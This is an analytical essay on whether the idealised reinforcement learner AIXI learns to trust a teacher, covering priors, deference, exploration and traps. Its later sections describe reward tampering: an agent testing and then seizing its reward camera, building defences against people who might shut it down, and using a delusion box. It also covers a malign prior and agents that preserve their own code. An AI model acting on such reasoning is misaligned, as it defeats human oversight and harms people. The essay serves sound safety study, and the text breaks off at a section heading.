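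If an empty box were a trap, so that opening it ended all future reward, a longer life would increase the loss from a failed test as fast as it increased the gain from a reliable teacher. Following the advice would then maximise expected reward only if AIXI started with *p* above about 0.8, however long it expected to live. If it started at 3 percent, it would never test the teacher. Some priors prevent AIXI from learning about a teacher in much the same way.

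### Reliable until cycle N

So far the teacher has been either reliable or random, but a perfect record also fits switching programs like those in the example of the voice and the two buttons. In these programs, the teacher names the right box until cycle *N* and the empty one from then on. Writing *N* into the program takes about K(*N*) bits, so its weight is about 2 to the power of minus K(*N*) times that of "always reliable", and no record before cycle *N* can change that ratio. A million good tips therefore rule out a switch at cycle 1,000 but are no evidence against one at cycle 1,000,001.

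In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), Hutter showed that after *n* identical observations, the universal predictor's probability that the next one will differ is 2 to the power of minus K(*n*), up to a constant factor. He also gives an upper limit for K(*n*) of about log₂ *n* + 2 log₂ log *n*, which is about 29 bits when *n* is near a million. For most numbers, K(*n*) is at least log₂ *n*. If we ignore the constants, the chance that the next tip is false after about a million good ones is usually between one in a million and one in 400 million.

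But some numbers are much easier to describe than their neighbours. A program might express 1,048,576 in a dozen bits, as two to the power of twenty, so the predictor's uncertainty at that cycle would jump to about one in 4,000. Hutter calls these "magic numbers" and concedes that they look odd, but notes that software engineers did expect trouble on 1 January 2000. If the agent doesn't know when the sequence began, it has to average over possible starting points, which smooths out the jumps.

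These doubts have little effect on the ordinary decision about the boxes. A teacher who will start giving false tips at cycle 1,000 is as good a guide in cycle 7 as one who never will. When the false tips start, AIXI loses 0.8 by opening one empty box, and can soon work out that it should open the other. The doubt matters when a single false tip could do lasting damage. If following a true tip gains 0.2 and the chance of a false one is one in 4,000, AIXI declines once a false tip would lose it more than about 800 units of reward, which is what the safe option yields in a thousand cycles.

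Over a long horizon, there are more dates *N* on which the teacher might become unreliable, but the total weight of these hypotheses is finite. The sum of 2 to the power of minus K(*N*) over all *N* is at most 1, so together they weigh no more than the hypothesis that the teacher is always reliable, again up to a constant. As each date passes with the teacher still reliable, AIXI discards the hypothesis that the teacher would become unreliable then. Its probability that the teacher will stay reliable for good therefore approaches 1.

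Laplace's rule of succession, a much older way of estimating such chances, gives zero probability that a teacher will never fail, however many good tips the teacher has already given. After *n* successes in a row, it gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next trial fails. After a million good tips, it therefore gives only an even chance that the next million will all be good. AIXI can believe in a permanently honest teacher because it favours simple hypotheses.

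It comes to believe this very slowly. A longer record does nothing to rule out a betrayal at a later date, and there is always a later date with a short description, such as step one billion or step 10 to the power of 100. The total remaining doubt shrinks more slowly than any rate a computer could calculate. The trigger could also be a condition instead of a date. "Reliable until the agent controls something valuable" may take few bits to write, and no number of tips about boxes will test it. We should probably worry more about this kind of betrayal than about one set for a particular date, because a deceitful human teacher would have a reason to behave that way.

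All of this assumes that "always reliable" is the shorter program. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) discusses the same assumption through Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the word "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue. "Always the same" is simpler than "the same so far, then different" on a natural choice of universal computer, but not on some others, where a long run of zeros does not guarantee a high probability that the next digit is zero. The predictions from different computers provably converge as data accumulate, but an agent that has to decide early whether to follow its teacher can't rely on that convergence.

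### What philosophers mean by deferring to an expert

Philosophers have mostly treated deference as a matter of belief. Gallow, in *Local and Global Deference*, distinguishes two rules. The local rule is that if an expert gives a claim a probability of 70 percent, you should too. The global rule is that you should condition on the expert's entire set of probabilities before adopting the one for that claim. Haim Gaifman showed in 1988 that the rules can differ, and Gallow proves that Gaifman's example is, in a good sense, the only case where they do. A teacher usually tells AIXI about one claim at a time, so the local rule is the more natural comparison.

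After six confirmed tips, AIXI breaks that rule. The teacher names a box with complete certainty, but AIXI assigns only an 83 percent probability to the teacher being right. It still opens the box, so following advice doesn't require adopting the adviser's beliefs.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call the global rule Reflection and start from a different problem with it, which is that experts can be unsure of their own expertise. Suppose you think *a* and *b* are equally likely. If *a* is true, the expert is 90 percent sure of *a*, and if *b* is true, the expert is 80 percent sure of *b*. If you learn that the expert is 90 percent sure of *a*, you should be certain of *a*, because the expert has that opinion only when *a* is true. This breaks Reflection, which requires you to be 90 percent sure, but you would obviously be better off letting this expert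 bet for you.

A popular repair, New Reflection, is too lenient. It has you adopt the opinions the expert would hold after learning what their own opinions are. Dorst and colleagues show that this permits deference to an "anti-expert" who always assigns 80 percent probability to the wrong answer. In a bet that pays 1 or loses 1, letting the anti-expert choose loses 1 every time, while choosing for yourself breaks even on average. AIXI would do better than either by betting against the anti-expert's choice.

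Their own proposal is that "deferring opinions is deferring decisions". You defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would rather use the expert's probabilities than your present ones. They prove that this is equivalent to Total Trust, the rule that on learning that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least *t*, your own estimate should be at least *t*. It is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. The proofs assume a finite set of possibilities. This fits AIXI if the possibilities are its possible histories, since its lifetime and its sets of actions and observations are finite.

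AIXI can't fully meet this standard with a teacher who is always certain. The teacher's estimate for the named box is 1, while AIXI's is 0.83 after six tips. If the safe reward were 0.9, the box would be the better choice by the teacher's probabilities, but AIXI would refuse it. The gap narrows as the record grows, but the late-betrayal hypotheses keep it from closing completely.

A more cautious teacher can do better. Suppose AIXI would consider the boxes equally likely without a tip. Each time, the teacher says "I am 80 percent sure it is this box", which makes AIXI 83 percent sure. AIXI then meets the condition for every decision that depends only on which box has the reward. Dorst and colleagues point out that most real deference is limited in this way. For example, we defer to weather forecasters about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out old bananas.

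Even here, they define a preference for the expert's probabilities over the ones you have *before* hearing from the expert. AIXI usually has a third option, to hear the advice and then decide for itself. If the safe reward were 0.82, playing safe would be better by the teacher's estimate of 80 percent, but the box would be better by AIXI's estimate of 83 percent. By the same reasoning as in Good's theorem, listening and then choosing has at least as high an expected reward as handing over the choice, provided AIXI hears everything the teacher's choice would depend on.

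The proviso can fail, because the teacher may see something it has no time to explain or that the agent couldn't understand. Ahmed and Salow give the example of a bettor who programs a computer to place a bet according to what a coin is made of. The bettor gains by making the bet depend on this fact, even if they never learn it. An AIXI in that position would have a good reason to let a teacher act in its place, but only while the teacher had information that it couldn't pass on to AIXI.

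### How deference lapses

Advice changes what AIXI does only if it changes what AIXI expects. If AIXI could already predict the advice with certainty, hearing it rules out none of the programs AIXI still considers possible, so the best action stays the same. The advice then adds no expected reward, and AIXI stops listening if listening takes even one cycle that could have earned reward.

Before that point, AIXI's deference declines in stages. Suppose the boxes follow a pattern that AIXI is gradually working out, and the teacher is right 90 percent of the time, with errors unrelated to AIXI's. If AIXI's forecast favours the left box and the teacher names the right one, AIXI divides its odds on the left box by 9. Because the safe reward is 0.8, AIXI opens a box only if the resulting odds on that box are better than 4 to 1.

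- If AIXI is less than about 69 percent sure of its own forecast, it opens the teacher's box.
- Between 69 and 97 percent, it takes the safe reward. The teacher can still talk it out of opening the left box but can no longer talk it into opening the right one.
- Above about 97 percent, it opens the left box whatever the teacher says.

By the end, AIXI no longer needs the teacher's tips, although the teacher is as accurate as at the beginning and AIXI trusts the teacher as much as before, except where its own forecast disagrees. Hutter's argument about examples implies that the better a teacher explains the pattern, the sooner the agent can do without the teacher.

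This applies to knowledge that the agent can learn once and reuse. If the boxes follow no pattern and the teacher looks inside them every morning, AIXI can never predict the answer without the tip, so it can keep deferring for as long as the teacher can look. A teacher who wants to stay useful therefore needs a supply of new facts, because the agent no longer needs the teacher for general rules once it has learned them.

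A learner may stop deferring to a teacher who knows far more than it does if their aims differ. In Dorst and colleagues' framework, the expert supplies the probabilities, but the person deferring supplies the values used to judge the outcomes. An expert who decides on your behalf is supposed to decide by what you want. But human teachers also have wants of their own, and AIXI values outcomes only by its reward.

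Suppose the teacher always knows where the reward is, but in some cycles wants AIXI to leave it there and so names the empty box. If AIXI can't tell those cycles apart from the others, it follows the tips as long as more than 80 percent of them point to the reward. If the teacher names the empty box in a quarter of the cycles, only 75 percent of the tips point to the reward, so AIXI takes the safe 0.8 every time, even though the teacher knows where the reward is.

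If the teacher wants to keep the reward only when the boxes are red, and AIXI learns to recognise this conflict, it opens the named box when the boxes are white and the other box when they are red. AIXI then collects a reward of 1 in every cycle, including those when the teacher wants to keep it.

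## Can a bad prior or too little exploration keep AIXI from learning whom to trust?

Either can keep AIXI from learning whom to trust. In the two-box example, AIXI came to trust a reliable teacher after a few confirmed tips. This worked because its prior gave the "reliable teacher" program a fair amount of weight and opening an empty box did no lasting harm. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs universal priors under which AIXI sticks to a fixed policy and never learns what reward other behaviour would bring.

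For pure prediction, switching universal computers changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant, because a predictor sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed right. This result is called an invariance theorem. AIXI sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, so a false belief about an action it never takes can last forever. Leike and Hutter conclude there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

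### The dogmatic prior

Pick any policy π that a computer could follow, such as "always press the left button". Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly as the ordinary universal prior ξ predicts, for as long as the agent follows π. At the first action that π would not have taken, ν switches to hell, with blank observations and no reward from then on. They then mix the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

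Here ε is a small number, say 0.01. The mixture ξ′ still counts as a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some weight in it, though 200 times less than before.

While AIXI follows π, each observation has the same probability under ν as under ξ, so no observation can shift weight between them. The share of the weight on ν stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 99 percent. The next step is to compare the rewards AIXI expects per cycle, assuming rewards lie between 0 and 1.

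- If it departs from π, it expects 0 with a probability of 99 percent and at most 1 otherwise. That comes to less than 0.01.
- If it keeps to π, it expects whatever ξ predicts for π.

AIXI therefore follows π as long as it expects more than 0.01 reward per cycle from doing so. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ the dogmatic prior because fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI would keep following a π that gets only every third bit right. It would then get a third of the maximum reward, less than the half it could expect from tossing a coin.

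Suppose the dogma is "take the safe reward of 0.8, whatever the teacher names", and AIXI sees inside both boxes at the end of each cycle. After a million correct tips, it is almost certain that the named box holds a reward of 1. But it is also 99 percent sure that opening any box leads to hell, and none of its observations bear on that belief. So AIXI believes the teacher's tips are accurate but doesn't trust the teacher in the sense of expecting reward from following them.

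The same construction can make AIXI defer completely to a teacher without trusting them. If the dogma is "do whatever the teacher says", AIXI obeys from the first cycle, before the teacher has any record, even if the teacher picks orders by tossing a coin. It keeps obeying when the orders earn 0.02 per cycle and ignoring them would earn 1.

This version is a flawed way to make an agent controllable. The prior has to define "the teacher says" in terms of AIXI's inputs, perhaps as words that arrive through a certain microphone, and AIXI would then obey anybody who reached the microphone. The theorem also needs a policy that dictates every action. A rule that applied only when an order arrived would leave AIXI free to unplug the microphone the rest of the time.

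A single forbidden action with a good result would refute ν, but AIXI never takes one. The teacher couldn't fix this by grabbing the robot's arm and opening a box with it, because AIXI's history would record the action AIXI chose, which was to leave the boxes alone. The teacher would have to start AIXI with a history that already includes a forbidden action and its harmless result. Even that would fail against a slightly worse prior, under which only departures from π after cycle one million lead to hell.

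### How strange does the prior have to be?

Leike and Hutter call these universal computers unnatural and hope their results will help people find natural ones. But nobody has a good definition of "natural". Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily universal computers simulate each other, and found that the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

A simpler test is to require short translation programs between the chosen computer and some reference computer. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference. Their figures suggest that the test could also miss some bad priors. It would easily reject their "indifference prior", which makes all actions look equally good for AIXI's whole life, because the translation takes as many bits as AIXI has cycles to live. But for the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, running ordinary programs on the rigged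 computer takes only 7 extra bits. Translating the other way takes enough bits to describe the ordinary computer, the policy and ε. "Do what the voice says" and "ignore the voice" are both short policies, so the test could accept a dogmatic prior built on either.

Under an ordinary prior, AIXI also gives some weight to the hypothesis that opening a box leads to hell. But it gives roughly as much weight to the hypothesis that leaving the boxes shut leads to hell, so the two more or less cancel, though not under the dogmatic prior.

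With a finite lifetime, any policy is the uniquely best one under some universal prior. "Ignore every teacher" is such a policy, so Hutter's unqualified "Yes" can't hold for every universal computer. Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI solves the trade-off between exploring and collecting reward automatically, or at least implicitly. This is correct when judged by AIXI's own prior, but a dogmatic AIXI never explores because exploring is never worthwhile under its prior.

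### Could the ordinary prior be malign?

Leike and Hutter had to rig the computer used to define the prior. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that the ordinary universal prior may be "malign" without such rigging, according to *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a later post that disputes the argument.

Some short programs describe whole universes, and intelligent life might evolve in a few of them. A civilisation there might want to influence agents elsewhere that predict with the universal prior. It could simulate such an agent's world faithfully up to an important decision and then change what happens next. AIXI could not tell the simulation from the real world. If the simulations had enough weight, the simulators would determine what AIXI expects to happen if it trusts its teacher at that point.

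Whether they have enough weight depends on how many bits each program needs. The honest program contains the laws of physics, the starting conditions and a pointer to the robot whose camera supplies the data. The rival program contains the simulators' physics and a pointer to their simulation. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth describes once thinking that the rival program had to be longer because it also has to pick out the robot. Wyeth now thinks this overlooked the bits that the honest program needs to single out a robot, since the universal prior doesn't assume that its data come from a decision-maker rather than, say, the inside of a star. Simulators would only bother with decision-makers, so their program can leave out most of that information.

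Wyeth still has many reservations. The simulators' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and contain a lot of computing power, and its inhabitants must care very much about influencing other universes. AIXI also slowly lowers the weight of these hypotheses each time an important moment passes without interference. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

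Another dispute is over how simulators with far less computing power than it takes to use the universal prior could understand it well enough to exploit it. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* says the argument needs understanding the prior to take much less computation than using it, but has not shown that it does. A reply in the discussion says such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency. Neither side has a proof, so it is hard to give the argument much weight for or against trusting a teacher. If the argument is right, the effect would resemble a dogma. In the discussion under *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth suggests that a malign hypothesis with too much weight could give AIXI a persistent false belief about how its rewards arise and keep it from exploring enough to correct it.

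### Giving up on a teacher too soon

AIXI can also stop exploring under a sensible prior. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of agents like AIXI, explains that the agent eventually decides that its policy is good enough and that the expected payoff doesn't justify exploring further.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* gives a small example that we can adapt to a teacher. Ignoring the teacher earns 0.5 in every cycle. Following the teacher earns 0 per cycle until the teacher has learned the job, and 1 per cycle from then on. AIXI can find out whether the teacher has learned only by following. It assigns a probability of 1/2 to the teacher never learning, and spreads the other 1/2 over all possible dates, with early dates more likely. Each cycle of delay makes a reward count 10 percent less.

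At the start, trying the teacher once has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for ignoring the teacher, so AIXI has reason to explore. But if it tries at cycle 100 and gets no reward, the probability that the teacher will never learn rises to 102 in 103. Another try would then be worth at most 0.46, so AIXI never follows the teacher again. If the teacher masters the job at cycle 101, AIXI won't find out, and for the rest of its life it will collect half the reward it could have had.

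### What more exploration would cost

The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would to maximise expected reward. BayesExp, an agent from Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis, does this in bursts, and its average performance approaches the best possible whichever universal computer it uses. Leike and Hutter object that it has to take actions even when, by its own estimates, they are very likely to be extremely dangerous or lose a great deal of reward.

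Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that the danger is unavoidable for any strongly asymptotically optimal agent, meaning one whose expected future reward, in every computable environment, approaches the best still achievable from its current position. An agent might press a red button five times, with poor results, and never press it again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives maximal reward forever after the sixth press. In that environment the agent would permanently fall short of the best achievable reward, so it can't be strongly asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning applies to every later press and to whole sequences of actions. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying everything as long as the opportunity keeps coming up.

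If an opportunity keeps recurring and each attempt at it has even a one in a million chance of destroying the agent, an endless series of attempts will destroy it with probability 1. Otherwise, the opportunities must eventually stop, perhaps because somebody has locked the agent away from everything dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call such an agent "incapacitated", and note that mental hospitals regard even a pen as a means of self-destruction. The theorem assumes that the agent isn't already on course for near-maximal reward forever, since it would then have little to gain from exploring further.

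The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. It requires only the best reward available from the agent's present position, so an agent caught in a trap meets it by getting as much reward as it can there. An agent that avoids a possible trap, meanwhile, may never learn whether it missed something better. As a child, one of the three wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and it bothered him that he might be missing out.

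Much of reinforcement learning avoids the issue by assuming that there are no traps, so an agent can recover from every mistake. Dogmatic priors also do much less harm under this assumption. Leike and Hutter note that a Bayesian agent learns to act optimally if it considers only a standard class of environments in which it can always get from any state to any other, and its planning horizon grows without limit. The founders of AIXI Labs object that assuming every mistake is recoverable removes the problem they want to solve, which is how an agent can generalise well enough to avoid traps it has never seen.

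### Warnings

An agent that can't test for traps has to learn about them some other way. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, write that whether AIXI avoids traps or walks into them depends on its prior, and that no agent can guarantee its own safety in fully general environments without outside guidance. They design an agent that lets a mentor explore for it, whereas plain AIXI has to rely on what it is told about traps.

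A warning can work even if AIXI barely trusts the teacher. AIXI refused a tip with a 1 in 4,000 chance of a ruinous loss, and for the same reason it will avoid a shortcut that a teacher it hardly believes calls a trap. It must first learn what warnings mean, but a teacher can show it that with small, recoverable harms. AIXI favours extending the lesson to permanent harms because "warnings come true" is a shorter program than "warnings come true unless the harm is permanent".

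The same arithmetic keeps AIXI from testing false warnings, so it never discovers that they are false. A teacher with a good record could keep it out of a harmless room for life with one false warning. An honest teacher's warnings and a dishonest teacher's false ones can produce exactly the same behaviour, and AIXI has no safe way to find out which kind of teacher it has.

### The anvil

The hardest trap to explain to AIXI is the destruction of its own hardware. AIXI's calculation happens outside its environment, just as the brain of Alexei, a video-game player in *Embedded Agency* (2019), is outside his game, so he never has to think about himself. None of AIXI's hypotheses places its own calculation on a computer inside the world, so critics worry that it would drop an anvil on that computer to see what happened, which they call the anvil problem.

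In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob Bensinger presents the worry as a dialogue between "Rob", who speaks for Bensinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and "Xia", an invented defender of AIXI. Xia proposes that the programmers solve it by teaching AIXI, lowering the reward a little whenever it starts to lift the anvil and rewarding it for backing away from volcanoes.

Rob answers that AIXI would learn what the programmers consider deadly, so it would have no reason to fear a danger that it expects them to miss. It would learn only that cliffs bring small, passing punishments, and might jump to check for a large reward at the bottom. It would also notice that a hand moves towards the punishment button each time it is punished. Once the hand was gone, a good Bayesian might well go back to the cliff edge to see if the punishments had stopped too. Xia suggests steadily increasing the punishments to teach AIXI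 to expect an enormous one. Rob points out that this relies on humans tricking the best predictor there is into making a false prediction.

Rob also argues that AIXI can't really expect to die, because the simplest program that fits a long life of ups and downs goes on producing ups and downs. This goes a little too far, because the universal prior includes programs that stop producing output, and Leike and Hutter note that we can read this as a chance of death. If rewards are never negative, AIXI values such an ending at zero, the same as hell. But AIXI would still need evidence that anvils lead to such an ending, and it can't collect any first-hand and survive.

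Stuart Armstrong is more hopeful about teaching in *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?* A human who controls the reward could lower it whenever anything dangerous came near AIXI, and raise it when AIXI looked after a robot that repairs AIXI. With enough variety in this training, AIXI would come to behave as if it valued its own survival, without ever representing itself. Armstrong doesn't promise that this would work, and says the human might need to be impossibly intelligent.

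A commenter replied that AIXI could instead learn the rule "a human sensing danger is bad". People overlook some dangers, so this rule predicts the rewards better than "danger is bad". AIXI would then have reason to remove the human's fear and continue its dangerous experiments. Armstrong called this a very valid point. As a rough example, suppose the human overlooks one danger in twenty. A program that predicts a drop in reward near danger with 95% probability has a log loss about 0.29 bits higher per danger than a program that correctly predicts which dangers the human overlooks. If the second program is 100 bits longer, AIXI gives it more weight than the first after about 350 dangers.

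In *Anvil Problem*, Fox mentions a different repair, proposed by Wyeth, which changes how AIXI behaves after actions it wouldn't have chosen. If something garbles plain AIXI's output, AIXI treats the odd action in its history as though someone else had chosen it. Wyeth's version recalculates what it would have chosen in every past cycle, and can compare this with what its cameras show its body doing. Engineers could then tamper with its hardware in small, harmless ways. The agent would learn that tampering breaks the link between its choices and its movements, and could infer that an anvil would break that link permanently.

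This lesson seems more promising because the evidence comes from the hardware rather than from a human's opinion of what is dangerous. Learning it still requires careful teachers early on. It also depends on the agent correctly recalculating its past choices, which is a strong assumption about a physical machine that people are tampering with.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) prove some results related to the anvil problem in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They study "joint AIXI", which treats its own actions and its observations alike as parts of the sequence it predicts. They apply Lattimore and colleagues' results about repeated bits to a world where the reward in each cycle equals the bit the agent has just output. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never properly learns even this simple rule unless its probabilities are rescaled.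 With rescaling, it learns every deterministic computable environment that keeps producing output.

The proof lets an adversary pick the actions, and joint AIXI might never pick those actions itself, so the failure is less serious than it looks. The proof also shows only that a variant of AIXI can fail to predict, which doesn't establish that plain AIXI would drop the anvil.

### Does training only replace one prior with another?

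Another commenter under Armstrong's post doubted that training is the right tool at all. Training AIXI means giving it a carefully chosen early history *s*₀. From then on, it behaves like a fresh agent whose prior is

$$P'(s) = P(s_0 s \mid s_0)$$

where *P* is the old prior and *s*₀*s* is the training history followed by whatever comes next. If the real aim is to change the prior, the commenter argued, we should decide which prior we want and build it in directly.

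The formula is right, but it applies to everything a Bayesian agent learns, so it is hardly an objection to training in particular. It is useful for showing which priors a teacher can change. Training can't shift weight between two programs that gave *s*₀ the same probability, so a dogma survives any training in which AIXI keeps to the dogmatic policy.

Building in the prior directly would avoid this problem, but someone would have to write "danger" as a program. That is much harder than recognising danger when it appears, which is all a teacher has to do.

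But recognising it isn't enough to defeat the commenter's rule. To teach AIXI to favour "danger lowers the reward" over "the human's noticing danger lowers the reward", a teacher would need cases where the two programs make different predictions and the first is right. As long as the human sets the reward, the second is right whenever they differ, because the human can't punish a danger that nobody has noticed. AIXI would also gradually lose any built-in preference for the first, because the second correctly describes where its rewards come from.

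## What happens when the teacher controls the reward?

A teacher who sets the rewards can get AIXI to obey almost any order. Suppose the teacher watches AIXI and presses a button that sends it a reward of 1 whenever it carries out an order. After a few dozen orders, AIXI puts most of its weight on programs in which obedience brings reward, so it obeys. But these programs also include some way for the reward to reach AIXI, and in some of them it is a button and a wire. In those, AIXI would get the same reward by pressing the button itself, and probably more, since it could press it in every cycle, including those when the teacher is asleep or dissatisfied with its work. This gives AIXI a reason to take control of the reward away from the teacher.

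### The box and the camera

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) develop this into a general argument about advanced agents. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. The box is never wrong, so any problem that follows can't be due to a badly chosen reward. A camera films the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the number as its reward.

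Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen: its reward equals the number on the box, or its reward equals the number the camera reads. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both make the same predictions, so more experience doesn't change their relative probability.

The agent can tell the two hypotheses apart with a sheet of paper. Suppose the box shows 0.6, and the agent writes a 1 on the paper and holds it in front of the camera. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The agent receives 1 and discards the box hypothesis. The agent loses almost no reward by running this test, because it would have received 0.6 anyway. The main risk is how people will react if they notice.

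No such experiment could give the agent evidence that its reward is the number on the box, because the agent learns about its reward only by receiving it. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent can never distinguish the message from what the message was about. If people send a large reward because something pleased them, the agent may infer that sending the reward was what pleased them, and no observation can refute this. AIXI might not need the sheet of paper to run the experiment, because a smudge on the lens that turns an 8 into a 3 would test the same thing.

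From then on, the agent maximises the number the camera records. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a host asked why the agent wouldn't just change its own code, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that it would run a real risk of people shutting it down, which would end the reward. The agent therefore needs to control both the number and anyone who might take that control back.

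The agent also has no reason to stop adding protection. If it has a million cycles left, reducing the chance of losing everything from one in a million to one in ten million raises its expected reward by 0.9, and nothing else it could do with its resources would raise its reward. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter write that such an agent would compete with us for every joule of usable energy to build a fortress around its camera.

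### Six premises

Cohen defends each of the six premises behind this conclusion in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. AIXI satisfies the first two by definition. Whether it satisfies the other four depends on its prior and its situation.

A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does, including about where its reward comes from. Critics such as Alex Turner object that reward shapes an agent in training without becoming its aim. Breeding from the best-performing dog in each litter, for example, produces dogs that perform well, but none of them needs to know how they were selected. Cohen replies by imagining an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 tries at each. It can't do well without working out what raises the score and then pursuing that. Critics also point out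 that people rarely pursue dopamine, the brain's own reward signal. Cohen answers that people have inborn drives, so they aren't pure reward learners. The video game example shows that a capable agent must be able to pursue reward, but not that it always will. Whether trained networks do is an empirical question, but AIXI is defined to maximise reward.

**Sensible experiments.** The agent understands the value of information and runs a test when what it could learn justifies doing so. Cohen's counterexample is a pessimistic agent, which judges every plan by the worst outcome among its plausible models and so might leave the paper alone. That agent took deliberate effort to design, though, and Cohen expects ordinary progress to produce agents that plan rationally under uncertainty.

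The argument assumes that the agent has no strong bias against the camera hypothesis. A chess program is a good counterexample. "The world is a chessboard and winning brings reward" is far shorter than "the world is a planet with a computer on it that simulates chess and stores the result in a memory cell", so the program may never consider the second. Cohen accepts this, but replies that an agent doing useful work in the real world has to know about computers and cameras anyway, so the camera hypothesis takes only a few more bits. AIXI also weighs possible reward functions by simplicity, as Genewein and colleagues note, so the strength of its bias depends on how many bits separate the two hypotheses.

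Suppose the camera hypothesis takes 20 more bits, which gives it a probability of about one in a million, and that controlling the camera would raise the reward by 0.1 per cycle. With 1,000 cycles left, AIXI would give up at most 0.0001 reward to run the test. With ten million cycles left, it would give up almost 1. A bias that keeps a short-lived agent from running the test may therefore be too small to stop a long-lived one.

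Teachers might try to enlarge the bias. A podcast host suggested covering the camera a few times in training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent has to receive this message too, perhaps through a second button. The hypothesis then becomes "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the second button", which is a little longer and fits the evidence just as well. Cohen left open whether many such complications could add up to a large enough bias.

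**The agent can run some test without losing much reward.** To prevent this, the agent's operators would have to make every possible test lose it a lot of reward, and Cohen doubts that people could anticipate them all. The premise fails for an agent that cares only about the next few rewards, since any experiment takes up a large part of the time that matters to it. It also fails if the agent stops receiving rewards and knows it, because no test is then possible. Such an agent would keep both hypotheses and try to satisfy both, by guarding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it and also putting great effort into improving the world so that the box showed a high number.

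**Control is possible.** Cohen's rule is that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve anything we can't find a theoretical argument against. This seems the loosest of the six, because it depends heavily on what counts as "rich enough". Cohen has also designed a set-up meant to be an exception, in which the agent can only show text to an operator sealed in a room with it, and cares only about rewards that arrive before the door opens. But Cohen says few developers would go to that much trouble unless the law required it.

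A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent at any game it is possible to win, including a contest with people over resources. Cohen argues that we couldn't rely on other advanced agents to guard against it, because they would have the same motive. The first agent could offer them all maximal reward forever, and they would have no reason to refuse. Cohen thinks that rewarding a guard only when the other agent fails would be unstable, since the first to gain an advantage would win everything. That is plausible, but nobody has proved it.

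Cohen's essay also gives a 10 percent chance that every dangerously advanced agent built without precautions against this problem would happen to violate at least one of the premises. This figure is a personal judgement that Cohen describes as deliberately optimistic.

### The delusion box

Concern about AIXI's reward channel is older than this argument. According to *Delusion Box*, an online reference entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that AIXI would find ways to control the channel. The entry is named after a device in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, which appeared a year before Hutter's list.

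A delusion box sits between the world and the agent's inputs. In each cycle, the agent outputs an ordinary action and a small program for the box. The program can change the observation and reward before they reach the agent. At first, the program passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked what four kinds of agent, all modelled on AIXI, would do with the box.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
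|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward | Sets its reward to 1 and can leave its other observations alone |
| Goal-seeking | Early achievement of a goal defined by its observations | Feeds itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | Feeds itself a series that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | The weight of the environments it can rule out | Avoids constant use, because its own inventions teach it nothing about the world outside |

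AIXI is the first of these. Let *P* be its probability that the box exists, and *r* the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least *P* per cycle. Not using it is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), even if AIXI would get perfect reward in a world with no box. AIXI therefore uses the box at the latest when

$$P > \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

If the reward for honest work is 0.5, AIXI switches away from it once it is 67 percent sure that the box exists, and this threshold rises to 91 percent if the reward is 0.9. A teacher can therefore delay the switch by giving higher rewards, but only until AIXI is confident enough.

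Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the agent either keeps its original code or becomes a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to output zero. An optimal reward maximiser gets a reward of 1 in every cycle if it keeps its code, and less if it doesn't. Maximising reward is therefore equivalent to keeping its code intact, and the agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive. The teacher's orders then matter to the agent only if they affect its survival.

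Ring and Orseau support these results with arguments, but mostly without rigorous proofs. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for general AI, since only it stays interested in the world. But it places no value on reward, so a teacher could not control it with a reward button. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends another proposal, which is to define the agent's utility over its model of the world instead of over its inputs.

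### Tampering with the signal or with the teacher

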